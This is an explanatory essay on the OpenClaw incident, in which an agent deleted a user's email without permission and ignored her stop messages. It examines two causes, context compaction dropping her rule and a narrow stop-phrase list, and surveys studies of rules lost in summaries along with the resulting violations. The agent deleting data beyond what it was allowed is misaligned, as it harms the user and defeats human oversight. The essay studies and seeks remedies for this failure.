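In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, connected her inbox to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people can control through chat apps. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting email anyway. At 6:00 she asked it what it was doing, and over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". The deletions continued until she ran to the computer that hosted the agent and stopped it. Willison (2026), a software developer, reproduced her posts and a screenshot of the chat on his weblog.

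Two separate things went wrong in what looks like a clear case of a model ignoring a person's blunt words. Neither seems to have been a model misunderstanding English.

The first was the loss of the original instruction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a session approaches the limit, the agent's software usually has a model summarise the history and then continues from the summary alone, a step called compaction. Yue reported that the instruction had worked well on a small test inbox, but that her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, and the instruction got lost. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) gives the same explanation and attributes it to her. Nobody appears to have published the summary, so her account is plausible but unconfirmed.

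The second was the failure of the stop messages, for which the program's code provides direct evidence. OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, a code change from the days after the incident, shows that the software compared each message with a fixed list. Before the change, a run halted only if the entire message was "/stop" or one of six words: stop, esc, abort, wait, exit or interrupt. "STOP OPENCLAW" did not match because of the extra word, though "Stop" alone would have.

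The developers added that phrase and "stop don't do anything", among others. According to OpenClaw (2026), the next test release also recognised "do not do that", but only if the message contained nothing else. The list in the code change still did not include "stop deleting my email".

The wording of the stop messages mattered because of an ordinary list of phrases, not because of a model trained on machine-written text. It is unclear whether the model saw her messages while it was working. OpenClaw's documentation mentions queued follow-up messages, which suggests that a message not on the list could wait until the current run ended. OpenClaw's *Release notes* (2026) for September describe a way to correct ongoing work before the model finishes its response, though only on some connections. The program's web interface already had a stop button, which avoids the wording problem if the person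 can reach it from a phone.

### Losing a rule and misunderstanding it

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the first part of the incident 100 times with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They gave it tools to read and delete email and told it "don't act until I tell you to". When the history passed 100,000 tokens, the software compacted it. A scripted user then sent a message such as "continue", which did not authorise any deletions.

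The agent deleted nothing in any session before compaction. This is evidence about wording, because the agent followed a short, casual rule through a very long history. After compaction, it deleted email without permission in 30 sessions.

The summary had dropped the rule in 75 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted email in 28 of those 75 (37%), compared with two of the 25 (8%) where the summary kept the rule. Most of the failures look like those of an agent that never received the instruction.

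The remaining 13 sessions are harder to explain, because the agent deleted email even though the scripted user had repeated the rule in the first message after compaction. The agent's context contained the rule in a human's words, but also a machine-written summary that could describe the task as deleting promotional messages and spam. Perhaps the model gave more weight to the summary because of how it was written. It seems more likely that the agent went wrong because the summary contradicted the person about the task, and a human-written summary with the same mistake might have done as much harm. Wang and colleagues did not compare machine-written summaries with human-written ones.

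Other experiments distinguish more clearly between a missing rule and a misunderstood one. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave seven models rules such as never sending email outside the company, and later asked them to do what the rules forbade. No model broke a rule that was visible in the full history or included in the summary. When the summary had dropped the rule, they broke it 38% of the time. In a further test, GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60% of runs when the summary omitted it, and in none when the rule was put back into the same summary. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) reports the same pattern, with no violations when compaction kept the limits on an agent and an 87% violation rate when it omitted them.

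Chen also had some models work from summaries that other models had written. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of runs with its own summaries and in 53% with DeepSeek's, so its good record depended on what its own summaries kept.

### Which instructions disappear

How often summaries lose a person's rules depends heavily on the test. In Wang and colleagues' main experiments, summaries kept 17% of the rules on average. But many of the histories were unrelated conversations joined together, with the rule usually in the first one, so a summariser could reasonably have treated it as out of date. Summaries kept more of the rules that occurred naturally in coding tasks, though never more than 28.6%.

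Real sessions give a less alarming figure. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, took 44 coding sessions from the collection by Baumann and colleagues and identified 269 requirements that users had stated before a compaction. The next summary kept 81% of them, according to a model that compared the two, or about 75% according to a second model. The losses were very uneven:

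| What the user specified | Lost in the next summary |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to work | 35.9% |
| What not to do or touch | 36.8% |

The last two rows are based on few instructions, but they differ greatly from the first row. Salle and colleagues suggest that the summariser keeps what it needs to continue the task. An agent can also work out much of what it is building from the files it has already written, but an instruction like "don't touch the tests" may appear only in the conversation. Summaries are therefore especially likely to lose typical human corrections, however they are worded.

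Repeated compaction makes this worse, because each summary builds on the previous one and a lost rule doesn't come back unless someone repeats it. On a benchmark with three rules against cheating, the first summary was missing about one rule on average, and the tenth about two. Newer or better summarisers may lose less. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.5 of the three rules per summary, compared with 2.7 for GPT-5.3-Codex. Asking the summariser to keep the rules only partly helps. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6, when prompted to compress while keeping safety rules, retained 53% of them after one round and 10% after five.

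A more reliable remedy is to store the person's rules separately from the summary. Wang and colleagues had a model collect the rules and attach them to each summary, which preserved more than 90% of them. Chen's version reattached each rule after every compaction and brought violations back to zero, using about 47 tokens. Collecting the rules still requires recognising a passing remark as a rule, which is easier for "never email anyone outside the company" than for "hmm, leave that one for now".

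### How to test the wording of corrections

None of these experiments shows that human wording weakens a person's control over an agent, because none of them changed the wording of a correction while keeping everything else the same. A direct test could start from recorded coding sessions. Researchers would cut each session off just before a real correction and let the agent continue from there twice, once with the person's words and once with a machine-style version:

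> no, keep the old signature

> Please retain the existing signature.

Both versions have five words and ask for the same thing. If the agent changed the signature more often after the first version than after the second, with the full history still in view, a lost instruction could not explain the difference. Researchers could ask a separate copy of the agent, at the same point, what the user wanted. A wrong answer would suggest that the agent had misunderstood. If the copy answered correctly but the agent still took the wrong action, that would suggest the agent understood the correction but gave it too little weight.

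They could then repeat the test with a compaction after the correction and count how often the summary keeps each version. The summariser might keep a polished sentence more often because it looks more like a formal requirement. In that case, people would have less control over the agent when they worded corrections less formally, even if the agent understood both versions equally well.

To follow the consequences over a longer session, the researchers would need a user who can react to what the agent does next. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) describes a simulator that could help. It infers from a recorded session what the user wanted and what led to each objection, so it objects to an early commit, for example, only if the new agent also commits early. It can write with or without imitating the length, punctuation and formality of the user's messages, so the researchers could vary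 the style while keeping the same aims. However, its individual replies scored 53 out of 100 for similarity to the real user's, and in about half of the replays it asked for extra work that the user had never requested. The people whose sessions are in the test should therefore write at least some of the corrections.

The test would have to be fairly large. If agents obeyed 95% of machine-style corrections and 90% of human ones, they would ignore human corrections twice as often, but researchers would need roughly 430 corrections of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need fewer if they compared the two versions at the same point in each session. To attribute the difference to machine-written training data, they would also need the four-cell test, with agents trained on human corrections and agents trained on simulated ones.
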